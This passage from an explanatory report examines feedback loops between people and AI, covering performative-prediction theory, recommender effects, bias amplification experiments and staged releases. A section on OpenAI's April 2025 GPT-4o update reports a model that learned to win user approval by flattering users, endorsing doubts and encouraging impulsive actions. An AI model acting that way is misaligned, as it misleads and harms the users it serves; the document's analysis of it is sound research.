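With a = 0.8, a 5-degree disturbance in the reactor shrinks to about half a degree in ten minutes. But in some loops with people, an early accident has a lasting effect, which is called path dependence.

Suppose a music service has two equally good new songs and has recorded one play of each. It recommends each song with a probability equal to its share of past plays, and every listener plays the song the service recommends. If the first listener gets song A, A then has two of the three plays, and its expected share stays at two-thirds however long the process runs, compared with one-third if the first listener gets song B. Over many identical copies of the service, A's final share would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, and Ensign and colleagues used simple urn models to study the predictive-policing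 loop.

The mathematics is certain, but it assumes that listeners always follow the recommendation. If one in ten ignores it and picks a song at random, the shares return towards 50 per cent, but very slowly, since each tenfold increase in plays removes only about a fifth of the expected gap. Pedreschi and colleagues report a related theoretical result by Jiang and colleagues, in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while some randomness in their choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

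Some reactors also have more than one stable temperature, so a chance event at startup can determine which one they settle at. But an engineer can shut a reactor down and restart it, while nobody can rerun the spread of a technology through a society to see which results were due to chance.

Writers often compare human-AI systems to the weather. The World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* (2017) argues that complex systems such as the weather and markets are often very sensitive to small changes, that their exact state is very difficult to know, and that large groups of people or AI programs are unpredictable for the same reasons. Pedreschi and colleagues likewise suggest that small changes in a recommender or in people's behaviour could produce a "butterfly effect". Neither work measures how fast small differences grow in a human-AI loop, so the comparison is still an analogy.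 The weather also has no people in it, so this sensitivity cannot be what distinguishes loops with people from industrial processes.

### No untouched comparison group

An engineer can test a new catalyst by putting it in one tank and leaving a second tank unchanged. The comparison works because nothing flows between the tanks. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a comparison may fail on an online platform. People who do not receive recommendations still see, read and copy those who do. This can violate the standard experimental assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

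Imagine that 20 per cent of messages contain a certain phrase before a company introduces a writing assistant. A person who uses the assistant includes the phrase in 10 percentage points more of their messages. People also copy the phrase from messages they receive, which raises everyone's use of it by up to 8 percentage points, in proportion to the share of people who have the assistant.

| People with the assistant | Use of the phrase by those who have it | Use by those who do not |
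|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Half | 34% | 24% |
| All | 38% | – |

An experiment on half the population shows a difference of 10 points, but giving the assistant to everyone raises use of the phrase by 18 points. The experiment underestimates the effect by almost half because its comparison group has already changed.

Even the predicted direction of an effect can be wrong. A few drivers with a navigation app may save time by taking side streets that other drivers don't use. But Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which navigation services could increase travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold.

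Kertész and colleagues point out that there is often no comparison group, because a company changes the system for everyone. They recommend statistical methods that account for people's influence on one another. Researchers can also assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to each condition, which reduces the problem if people in different towns seldom interact. The size of the problem depends on how people use the system. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet probably influences few other people, so an ordinary experiment may work well.

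### New models before the old effects are known

Engineers can estimate the reactor's coefficients only if it stays the same for long enough. Pedreschi and colleagues think people and machines now influence each other faster than ever, partly because companies can retrain AI systems with little or no human oversight. Large language models also change quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published a system card for its successor in June.

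Suppose a researcher wants to measure an effect of 1 percentage point on a weekly statistic that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the weeks are independent, the standard error of the average after n weeks is 4/√n, so it takes 64 weeks to reduce it to half a point. If the company replaces the model after 12 weeks, the standard error is still about 1.2 points, which is larger than the effect.

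A company with millions of users has much less noise in its data and can measure immediate reactions within days. But having more users doesn't shorten the time needed to observe slow effects, such as whether people who rely on a model for years lose a skill. By the time a five-year effect can be measured, the model that caused it will be long out of use.

Frequent model replacement also undermines control charts, whose limits must be calculated from a stable period. Repeated retraining settles down by itself under some conditions, but each new kind of model may restart the process.

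Outsiders can't easily judge how far this prevents prediction, because they rarely see what a system recommended or how often the company retrained it. Some of the apparent unpredictability may therefore come only from their lack of access.

### Pedreschi and colleagues' version of the argument

Pedreschi and colleagues bring several of these difficulties together. They think AI has magnified five features of the way people and technology shape each other. Recommendations are now present on every online platform, and personal data make them more persuasive. Recommendations also leave a lasting record of what the system suggested and what people chose. Retraining makes the loop faster, and the huge number of interactions between users and products makes it more complex. The paper accepts that people and technology have always shaped each other, as they did with the printing press, radio and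 television, and that librarians and advertisers made recommendations long before computers did.

Not all of this makes people harder to predict. Such a complete record of a plant would help an engineer predict its behaviour, and people who reliably follow recommendations are easier to forecast than people who do not. Speed and complexity support the argument better, but complexity does not prove it because, as Kertész and colleagues note, a population can behave regularly even when individuals do not. The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet found such regularities in births, crimes and marriages.

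Complexity makes it risky to infer the behaviour of a population from that of its members. Suppose three people each read one book, all different. A recommender then persuades each of them to read the same two books. Each person's reading has become more varied, but the group now reads two titles instead of three. Kertész and colleagues call this the "diversity paradox" and say that recommendation systems produce it. Researchers who followed only individuals would conclude that reading had become more varied, when across the group it had become less so.

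Pedreschi and colleagues write that researchers know little about the parameters that govern the loop, and therefore about how to predict it. They propose measuring the outcomes each time a company retrains its system. They do not claim that the loop is unpredictable in principle, and better data could make their assessment out of date. Most of their evidence concerns systems that recommend posts, products or routes, which have a much narrower range of uses than a language model.

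### Uses that nobody listed

The engineer knows before running any trials that the valve can only let through more water or less, but the developer of a language model has no complete list of what the model can do. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to be better at learning from examples in its prompt, but did not predict every task that people would find it could do. Nobody can run a trial of how people will respond to an ability that has not yet been discovered.

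Suppose a company tests a writing assistant on 1,000 pupils and accurately measures its effect on their homework. After its release, pupils discover that they can also use it to forge convincing letters from parents excusing absences. Schools begin to telephone parents to check, and some parents stop writing letters. The trial did not estimate any of these effects. In a larger trial, a pupil might have happened to discover this use, but more data about homework would not have helped.

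In Lucas's equation, the discovery of a new ability adds a component to x that has no past values from which to estimate its effect. Lucas's remedy was for governments to announce their rules in advance, which makes people's responses easier to forecast. That remedy fails here because a developer cannot announce an ability it has not found.

The discovery can then affect the next model. The company may train it on users' conversations, which could make it better at writing letters, or train it to refuse such requests. Either change may have unplanned effects, as when training on insecure code changed how models answered unrelated questions. People then look for new uses for the new version. A wrong forecast of a model's abilities therefore leads to a wrong forecast of people's behaviour, and then of the data for the next round of training.

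The first steps of this argument are well supported. Models have unplanned abilities, people discover some of them after release, and nobody can measure how people respond to an ability before someone knows about it. But the overall response may still be predictable. Pupils forged letters long before language models existed, so a head teacher could have guessed how schools would react. A few summary variables, such as the share of written work that models produce, might predict the main changes without a complete list of uses, much as pressure and temperature describe a gas without tracking each molecule. Nobody has yet established such variables for people who use AI.

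The argument is most convincing for unplanned abilities that also appear abruptly. Researchers can watch how people respond to a gradually improving ability while its effects are still small, but if an ability appears abruptly in a model that millions of people already use, the first data on their response come from the full-scale release.

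## The case that such loops can be modelled and steered

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that if people respond to a forecast in a regular way, the forecaster can allow for their response and publish a figure that is still right after they react (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*).

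Suppose a candidate will get 30 per cent of the vote, plus half a percentage point for every point that a published poll gives her. A poll that gives her 40 per cent will be wrong, because she will then get 50, but one that gives her 60 per cent will be right. A correct forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. But the pollster has to know how voters respond to find that forecast.

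### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, studied models that companies retrain again and again. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once a company has deployed that model. In each round, the company collects data from D(θₖ) and trains the model that fits them best:

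θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₖ)

A model is stable if this step gives the same model back. Whether retraining is sure to reach such a model depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far people's behaviour shifts when the deployed model changes by one unit. The size of the shift is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
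- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. If it is high, the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, so the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, which is the same as

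ε < γ/β

then each round of retraining shrinks the difference between any two starting points, and the process converges to a single stable model θ*. After k rounds,

|θₖ − θ*| ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · |θ₀ − θ*|

The company does not need to know D(θ) in advance. It only has to keep retraining on the data that come in.

Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples showing that a loop can fail to settle if any one of the three conditions is broken, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still states the theorem with all three. But a loop that breaks a condition may settle anyway. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that kept retraining a credit-scoring model on 18,357 real records. Applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. When the bank updated its model in small steps, the model converged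 for low values of ε and diverged for high ones, although none of the values met the theoretical condition for that procedure. Because the applicants' response was a formula, the simulation tests the mathematics but provides little evidence of how borrowers behave.

### A worked example

Suppose a video app predicts that a visitor will watch for θ minutes and queues up that much video. Visitors watch for 10 minutes on average when the queue is empty, and each queued minute adds ε minutes, so the average is 10 + εθ. The company trains the model with squared loss, (z − θ)², where z is the time a visitor watched, so the best prediction is the average time. For this loss, γ and β are both 2, and the threshold is ε = 1.

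With ε = 0.5 and an empty queue at the start, the first trained model predicts 10 minutes. Visitors then watch for 15, so the second model predicts 15, and the third predicts 17.5. The predictions settle at 20, because a queue of 20 minutes leads people to watch for 20. In general, the stable point solves θ = 10 + εθ, which gives

θ* = 10/(1 − ε)

| ε | First model | Second model | Third model | Settles at | Rounds to cover 99% of the distance |
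|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 18.5 | 25.7 | 66.7 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 200 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | Diverges | – |

With ε = 1.2, the gap between successive predictions keeps growing. Viewing time would have to stop growing at 24 hours a day. The app's prediction of 1,440 minutes would then be correct and the loop would be stable, which shows that a stable loop can still be bad.

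A loop can also be stable and still hard to predict. If ε is 0.85 in one loop and 0.95 in another, their third models differ by less than 3 minutes, but the first loop settles at 66.7 minutes and the second at 200. Mistaking 0.85 for 0.95 would therefore hardly change the forecast for the next few rounds, but it would triple the long-run forecast. An error of the same size matters much less far from the threshold, since the loop settles at 12.5 minutes if ε is 0.2 and at 14.3 if it is 0.3.

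Loops near the threshold are also slow. If the company retrained every month, the loop with ε = 0.95 would take seven and a half years to cover 99 per cent of the distance, and the company would probably have replaced the app by then.

### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest possible loss after people have responded to it. In the video example, the stable model is also optimal, provided that the spread of viewing times does not depend on the length of the queue. The same paper gives a coin-flipping example in which the stable and optimal models differ, and an invented school can illustrate it.

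The school has two groups of pupils of equal size. Its model predicts that 50 + θ per cent of the stronger group and 50 − θ per cent of the weaker group will pass an exam. Pupils respond to the prediction, so the true pass rates are 70 + 0.2θ and 30 − 0.2θ per cent. The stable model has θ = 25. It correctly predicts pass rates of 75 and 25 per cent.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest loss, has θ = 33.3. It predicts pass rates of 83 and 17 per cent, when the true rates are 77 and 23, but its average squared error per pupil is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The error is lower because the exaggerated predictions push pass rates closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. They also cause fewer of the weaker pupils to pass, so the optimal model may be worse for the people it describes.

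Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company sees there give it no reason to change its model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when ε is small and γ is large, every stable model is close to every optimal one. A company then has little to gain from steering. The gain also depends on how much a company can change people's behaviour. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, this power is greatest for a monopoly and falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes.

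### Tools for measuring and steering a loop

Engineers estimate a reactor's response by moving the valve, and a company can estimate people's responses by randomising what they see. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, tried this on a predictive model in a working search engine. Switching off such a model is often impractical because other software depends on it, so they proposed adding a little random noise to its predictions. Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, later predictions will vary with it only if the system contains feedback.

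In the video app, the company could add or remove a few random minutes from each visitor's queue. The slope of viewing time against the added minutes estimates ε, with a standard error of about

σ/(s·√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of viewing times, s is that of the added noise, and n is the number of visitors. If σ is 10 minutes, s is 1 minute and n is 250,000, the standard error is 0.02, and a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.04 either way. An estimate of 0.5 then gives a long-run forecast of 18.5 to 21.7 minutes, which is good enough for most purposes. An estimate of 0.85 gives 53 to 91. More noise would narrow these ranges, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that it also makes the published predictions worse.

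The company has to record what the model predicted as well as what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that even these records may not be enough to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the characteristics it was based on, unless the predictions contain some randomness or meet certain other conditions.

Withholding a new model from some users provides a comparison group, but as Pappalardo and colleagues explain, the model still affects those users through other people. A company can also measure this indirect effect by varying the share of users with access from town to town. In the earlier example of a writing assistant, people without it used a certain phrase in 20 per cent of messages when nobody had it and in 24 per cent when half the population did. A town where a quarter of people had it would show 22 per cent. Extending this trend to full release gives 28 per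 cent, and adding the assistant's direct effect of 10 points gives a forecast of 38 per cent, which is correct. The method assumes that the trend is a straight line, which might not hold if behaviour changes suddenly once enough people use the assistant.

A staged release can supply such data. The company gives the model to 1 per cent of users, then 10, then 50, and writes down what it expects before each stage. If the result falls outside the expected range, the company pauses the release or returns to the old model, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests basing the level of care on both how strongly a model could change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be.

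Companies can also slow retraining by releasing new versions less often and collecting more data for each. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this takes fewer releases but more data to reach a stable point, and that it converges faster than constant updating when people respond more strongly.

Another way is to move the model only part of the way towards the latest data, which helps when a loop overshoots. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a side road will have θ cars, and the true number is 500 − 1.5θ because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy. The stable prediction is 200. An app that starts at 180 and always switches to the latest count will predict 230, then 155, then 267.5. If it moves only halfway each time, it will predict 205, then 198.75, and eventually settle at 200.

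Smaller steps slow a runaway loop but do not stop it. In the video app with ε = 1.2, steps a tenth of the size would slow the growth from 20 per cent a round to 2 per cent, giving the company time to notice it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once ε reaches γ/β, updating in small steps can fail whatever step sizes the company chooses.

### Loosening the theorem's assumptions

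The original theorem does not cover large language models. It requires a loss with a single valley, and a neural network's loss usually has many. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, however much people have learned in between. Other researchers have since relaxed these assumptions.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement on the shape of the loss by measuring sensitivity to changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, because people react to a model's predictions and never see its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list further extensions. Brown and colleagues allow people's response to depend on earlier models, and Narang and colleagues allow several companies to influence the same people. Bertrand and colleagues prove that training generative models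 partly on their own output converges if the amount of that output in the training data is small enough. These results still require the feedback to be weak or regular enough in some sense.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the condition on people's response to allow for responses that jump when a prediction changes only slightly. For example, some schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so two pupils with almost the same prediction may have quite different prospects. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools.

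Retraining on only the latest data can fail badly in such cases. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is 0.5 or lower, and 0 whenever it is higher. The predictions will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. But if the company trains each model on all the data collected so far, the predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 0.5.

Farina and Perdomo proved a general version of this for "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model in hindsight, even if the data change in response to each choice. If a company picks at random among the models that such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is nearly stable, meaning no single model would do much better on the data the mixture generates. For convex losses, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, and for squared loss it shrinks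 faster.

This is a strong answer to the fear that retraining can never catch up with its own effects, but a weaker one to the claim that people's behaviour is unpredictable. The mixture can be stable while behaviour swings with whichever model the company deploys, and the proof cannot be used to predict where the process will end up. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo analyse also need losses with a simpler shape than a language model's.

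If the company wants a single stable model, strong feedback can make it extremely hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one just above the threshold is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own. Researchers know of no efficient general method for that problem. The result holds even for a squared loss and a linear response, when the model has many parameters that must stay within fixed limits. It concerns the worst case, and many loops will be much easier, including the video example, where the stable model can be found with one line of algebra.

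### Industrial plants also surprise their operators

Industrial plants are less predictable than the contrast with them may suggest. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Other readings suggested the system contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. In IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, the sociologist Charles Perrow recalls reading the reports and concluding that the problem went much deeper than faulty machines or careless operators.

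In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow attributed such disasters to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow thought that some accidents are inevitable where both properties are present, which is why he called them "normal". A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

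Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. According to a *Book Review* from Ohio University, operators also need freedom to act quickly when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling calls for central control.

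Feedback loops in industrial plants also include people's reactions to readings and forecasts. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* reproduces Perrow's list of six system components, which includes procedures and operators alongside equipment. At Three Mile Island, the operators' beliefs about the reactor changed how they ran it, and so changed its condition.

The contrast seems partly right, because the plant's physics does not respond to forecasts. Water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature whatever the operators expect. After an accident, engineers can work out what happened and apply the same physical laws to the next reactor, whereas a study of how people used last year's chatbot may not apply to this year's. But both kinds of loop contain people who react, so the difference is how much of the loop consists of them.

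Perrow's argument shows only that industrial plants can be unpredictable, which does not make loops between people and AI any easier to predict. His idea of coupling is more useful for anyone hoping to steer them. A company that retrains a model every few months can delay the next version or withdraw the current one, while the operators at Three Mile Island had only hours to act. Automatic retraining would tighten the coupling, and publishing a model's parameters would make the model impossible to withdraw, because other people would keep their copies.

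### Measurements that would decide how far the theory applies

A company could test whether the theory works for a language model by choosing a few summary variables, such as the hours people spend with the model each week or the share of their messages that follow its wording. At each release, it would randomise small changes to the model's behaviour and estimate ε for every variable. It would scale each ε so that the threshold is 1, as in the video example, and repeat some tests on whole towns to capture people's influence on one another.

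Suppose six successive releases all give estimates close to 0.3, with a standard error of 0.02. The loop is then far below the threshold, and the sensitivity is steady enough for long-run forecasts. In the video example, the forecast would fall between about 13.5 and 15.2 minutes. An estimate of 0.98 with the same standard error would leave even the long-run direction in doubt, because the true value might be above 1.

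Changes in ε between releases matter as much as its level. If the estimates for three releases are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, retraining would converge if nothing else changed, but the trend would take ε past 1 in three more releases. Modellers can include a steady trend like this in their equations. If the estimates jump by 0.2 in either direction from one release to the next, each will be out of date before anyone can use it, and Lucas's objection to economic models will apply in full. Outsiders could check any of these cases by asking the company to publish its forecast for each release in advance, then comparing its errors with those of a forecast of no change in people's behaviour.

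The hardest test of the theory would be a release in which the model had abruptly gained an unplanned ability. A small change in the model might then produce a large change in behaviour, and an ε estimated from the old model's outputs could be useless for the new kind of output. If the same summary variables and roughly the same ε still predicted how people responded, forecasters would not need a complete list of the model's abilities. If the estimates failed at every such release, the theory would be useful only in the periods between such releases.

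## What studies of people using AI show about the loop

To forecast or steer a loop between people and AI, we need to know how people respond to AI. Researchers have measured parts of that response in experiments and in records of finished work, and OpenAI has described how one of its products went wrong. However, an experiment without AI provides the clearest evidence that people's influence on one another can make a forecast fail.

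### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Most came from a site popular with American teenagers. A randomly chosen fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the team could compare how the songs' popularity developed in eight separate groups from the same starting point.

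The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The site listed the songs in random order the first time and from most to least downloaded the second time.

The team measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song gets 2, 5 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the differences are 3, 3 and 6 points, so its unpredictability is 4 points. Because chance alone would produce some difference, the team made the same comparison between random halves of the independent group, whose members had not influenced one another. In both versions, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and the difference was larger when the site sorted songs by popularity. Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this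 uncertainty, since neither differed systematically between worlds.

Some forecasts would still have been right. The songs that the independent group liked best never did very badly, and those it liked least never did extremely well, although almost any other result was possible. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A forecaster who predicted bigger hits wherever people could see the counts would have been right in all 16 cases, but could not have predicted which songs would become hits.

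The second version is weaker evidence about the effect of sorting, because more than the order of the songs had changed. Salganik and colleagues report that 74 per cent of its participants were female, compared with 36 per cent in the first, but doubt that this mattered much. The market was also artificial, because people could take part only once and could not discuss the songs, and there was no advertising. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

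*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed people false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as in Merton's story of the bank. Software that only counts and sorts can therefore change what people choose without learning anything about them.

### A slight bias that a network enlarged

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) put a trained network between two groups of people. The first group, of 50, saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets, half of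 them sad. It labelled 65 per cent of them sad.

The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53 per cent of the answers are "sad" and a network can find no pattern in them, it will be right most often by always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on two artificial sets of answers, both with 53 per cent "sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but it answered "sad" every time when the answers were random. The real participants were in between, with 63 per cent of their answers correct.

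A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. In a further 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They absorbed the network's bias and applied it to new faces. Before seeing the network's answer, they answered "sad" in 56.3 per cent of these trials, and the figure rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last.

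To test whether people pass on a bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the network with another group of people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. The researchers also ran both versions with false labels, telling participants that the network was a person or that the people were an AI.

| Source of the second opinion | Label that participants saw | Rise in "sad" answers above their own baseline | Answers changed after a disagreement |
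|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the network's answers and the AI label contributed to the effect. People were about three times as likely to give way to human answers when they thought an AI had produced them. This makes forecasting harder, because people's trust in AI may change. If it falls, the response researchers measured in 2024 will overstate later effects, much as the coefficients Lucas described became outdated when people's expectations changed.

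In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with one algorithm that was always correct, one that overstated the figure by about 25 points, and one that was inaccurate but unbiased. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both influenced them equally. A company that relies on asking users how much its model affects them may therefore miss its harmful effects.

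These results partly support the view that researchers can model such loops. People's responses were gradual, moved in a consistent direction, and grew with exposure. But people who see 12 faces for half a second have little evidence to weigh against the AI's answer, while someone who asks a chatbot about their own job usually has more. Glickman and Sharot report that images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, also made people's social judgements more biased. That finding is closer to ordinary use, though it still comes from an experiment.

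The researchers did not train a second network on the new group's answers, which would have shown whether the bias kept growing. The bias was 3 points in the first group, 15 in the network and 6 in the next group of people. If a second network enlarged those 6 points as the first had enlarged the 3, the bias would keep growing until it reached a limit. However, how much a network enlarges a bias depends on how consistent its training answers are, and people who did the task alone lost their initial bias after the first block, so the two measured steps are not enough to show where the loop would settle.

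### What recommenders do to variety

Recommendation systems have run such loops for much longer than chatbots, but studies conflict on whether they narrow people's choices, partly because researchers measure different kinds of variety. Pappalardo and colleagues collected 144 studies of these systems and distinguish the variety of things one person chooses, the variety of people who choose one thing, and the variety across a whole population.

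These can diverge, as in a hypothetical bookshop with 100 customers and 100 specialist titles. Each customer buys two of the titles, and each title has two buyers. The shop then introduces a recommender that suggests the same three bestsellers to everyone. Each customer now buys all three bestsellers and one specialist title, and each specialist title has one buyer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
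| Titles bought by each customer | 2 | 4 |
| Buyers of each specialist title | 2 | 1 |
| Different titles sold | 100 | 103 |
| Share of sales from the three most popular titles | 3% | 75% |

As in the diversity paradox, each customer's reading became more varied while customers' purchases became more alike. A researcher would correctly find more variety by counting titles per customer, and much less by measuring the bestsellers' share. Even the two measures of the whole shop give different results, since it sold slightly more titles while its sales became far more concentrated.

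Studies also conflict because each research method has its own weakness. Outside researchers can analyse large numbers of records from a platform, but they can't easily tell whether people chose an item because the software suggested it or because they already wanted it. A randomised experiment separates the two better but requires access to the platform's users and software. Companies routinely run such experiments, but outside researchers have limited access to the results.

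Simulations don't require access to a platform, and anyone can repeat them, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave. If a researcher assumes that simulated customers accept most suggestions, the simulated purchases will probably converge, whatever real customers would do. Terms also vary between studies, and Pappalardo and colleagues note at least 12 definitions of "polarisation".

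Disagreement between studies is therefore weak evidence that people's responses to recommenders are hard to predict. Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers reported all three kinds of variety for the same platform and period. Any that remained would be better evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

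OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning with a mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This completed the loop, because users' reactions to one model now helped train the next.

OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, so the problem may have come from the combination, as in Perrow's account of industrial accidents.

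OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

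The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on those ratings, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A larger trial with the same measures would only have given a more precise estimate of user approval.

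The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

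This is a rare case in which a loop ran through retraining in a product that millions of people used, but OpenAI's account is not a controlled study. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no measurements of how much flattery had increased and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Other research makes the explanation more plausible. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic answers made people trust, prefer and depend on a model more. The same answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, so users may reward a behaviour that harms them.

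OpenAI failed to forecast the result even though it had the model, the users' data and a live trial. This is evidence that access to data is not enough to make such forecasts. But the company noticed the problem within two days and reversed it, so it could steer the loop without an accurate forecast. The flattery was easy to notice because many people saw it at once. A slow change in users' habits would be much harder to detect. OpenAI also withdrew the model too soon for anyone to learn how months of flattery would have affected people.

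OpenAI also writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. The company had not made this use a main focus of its safety work. This change in how people used the model made a flattering version more dangerous than it would have been before.

### Whether chatbots make people write and think alike

Qiu and colleagues proposed the "lock-in hypothesis" in 2025. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the idea that the output of generative models reinforces the models' own tendencies over time and can fix a culture in place. For this to happen through human writing, models would have to give less varied answers than people do, people would have to carry those answers into their own work, and later models would have to learn from that work.

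In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how varied models' answers are. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Their main results cover 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

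Jiang and colleagues found that in 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. The researchers worry that this "artificial hivemind" will make human thought more uniform, but they measured only the models' answers.

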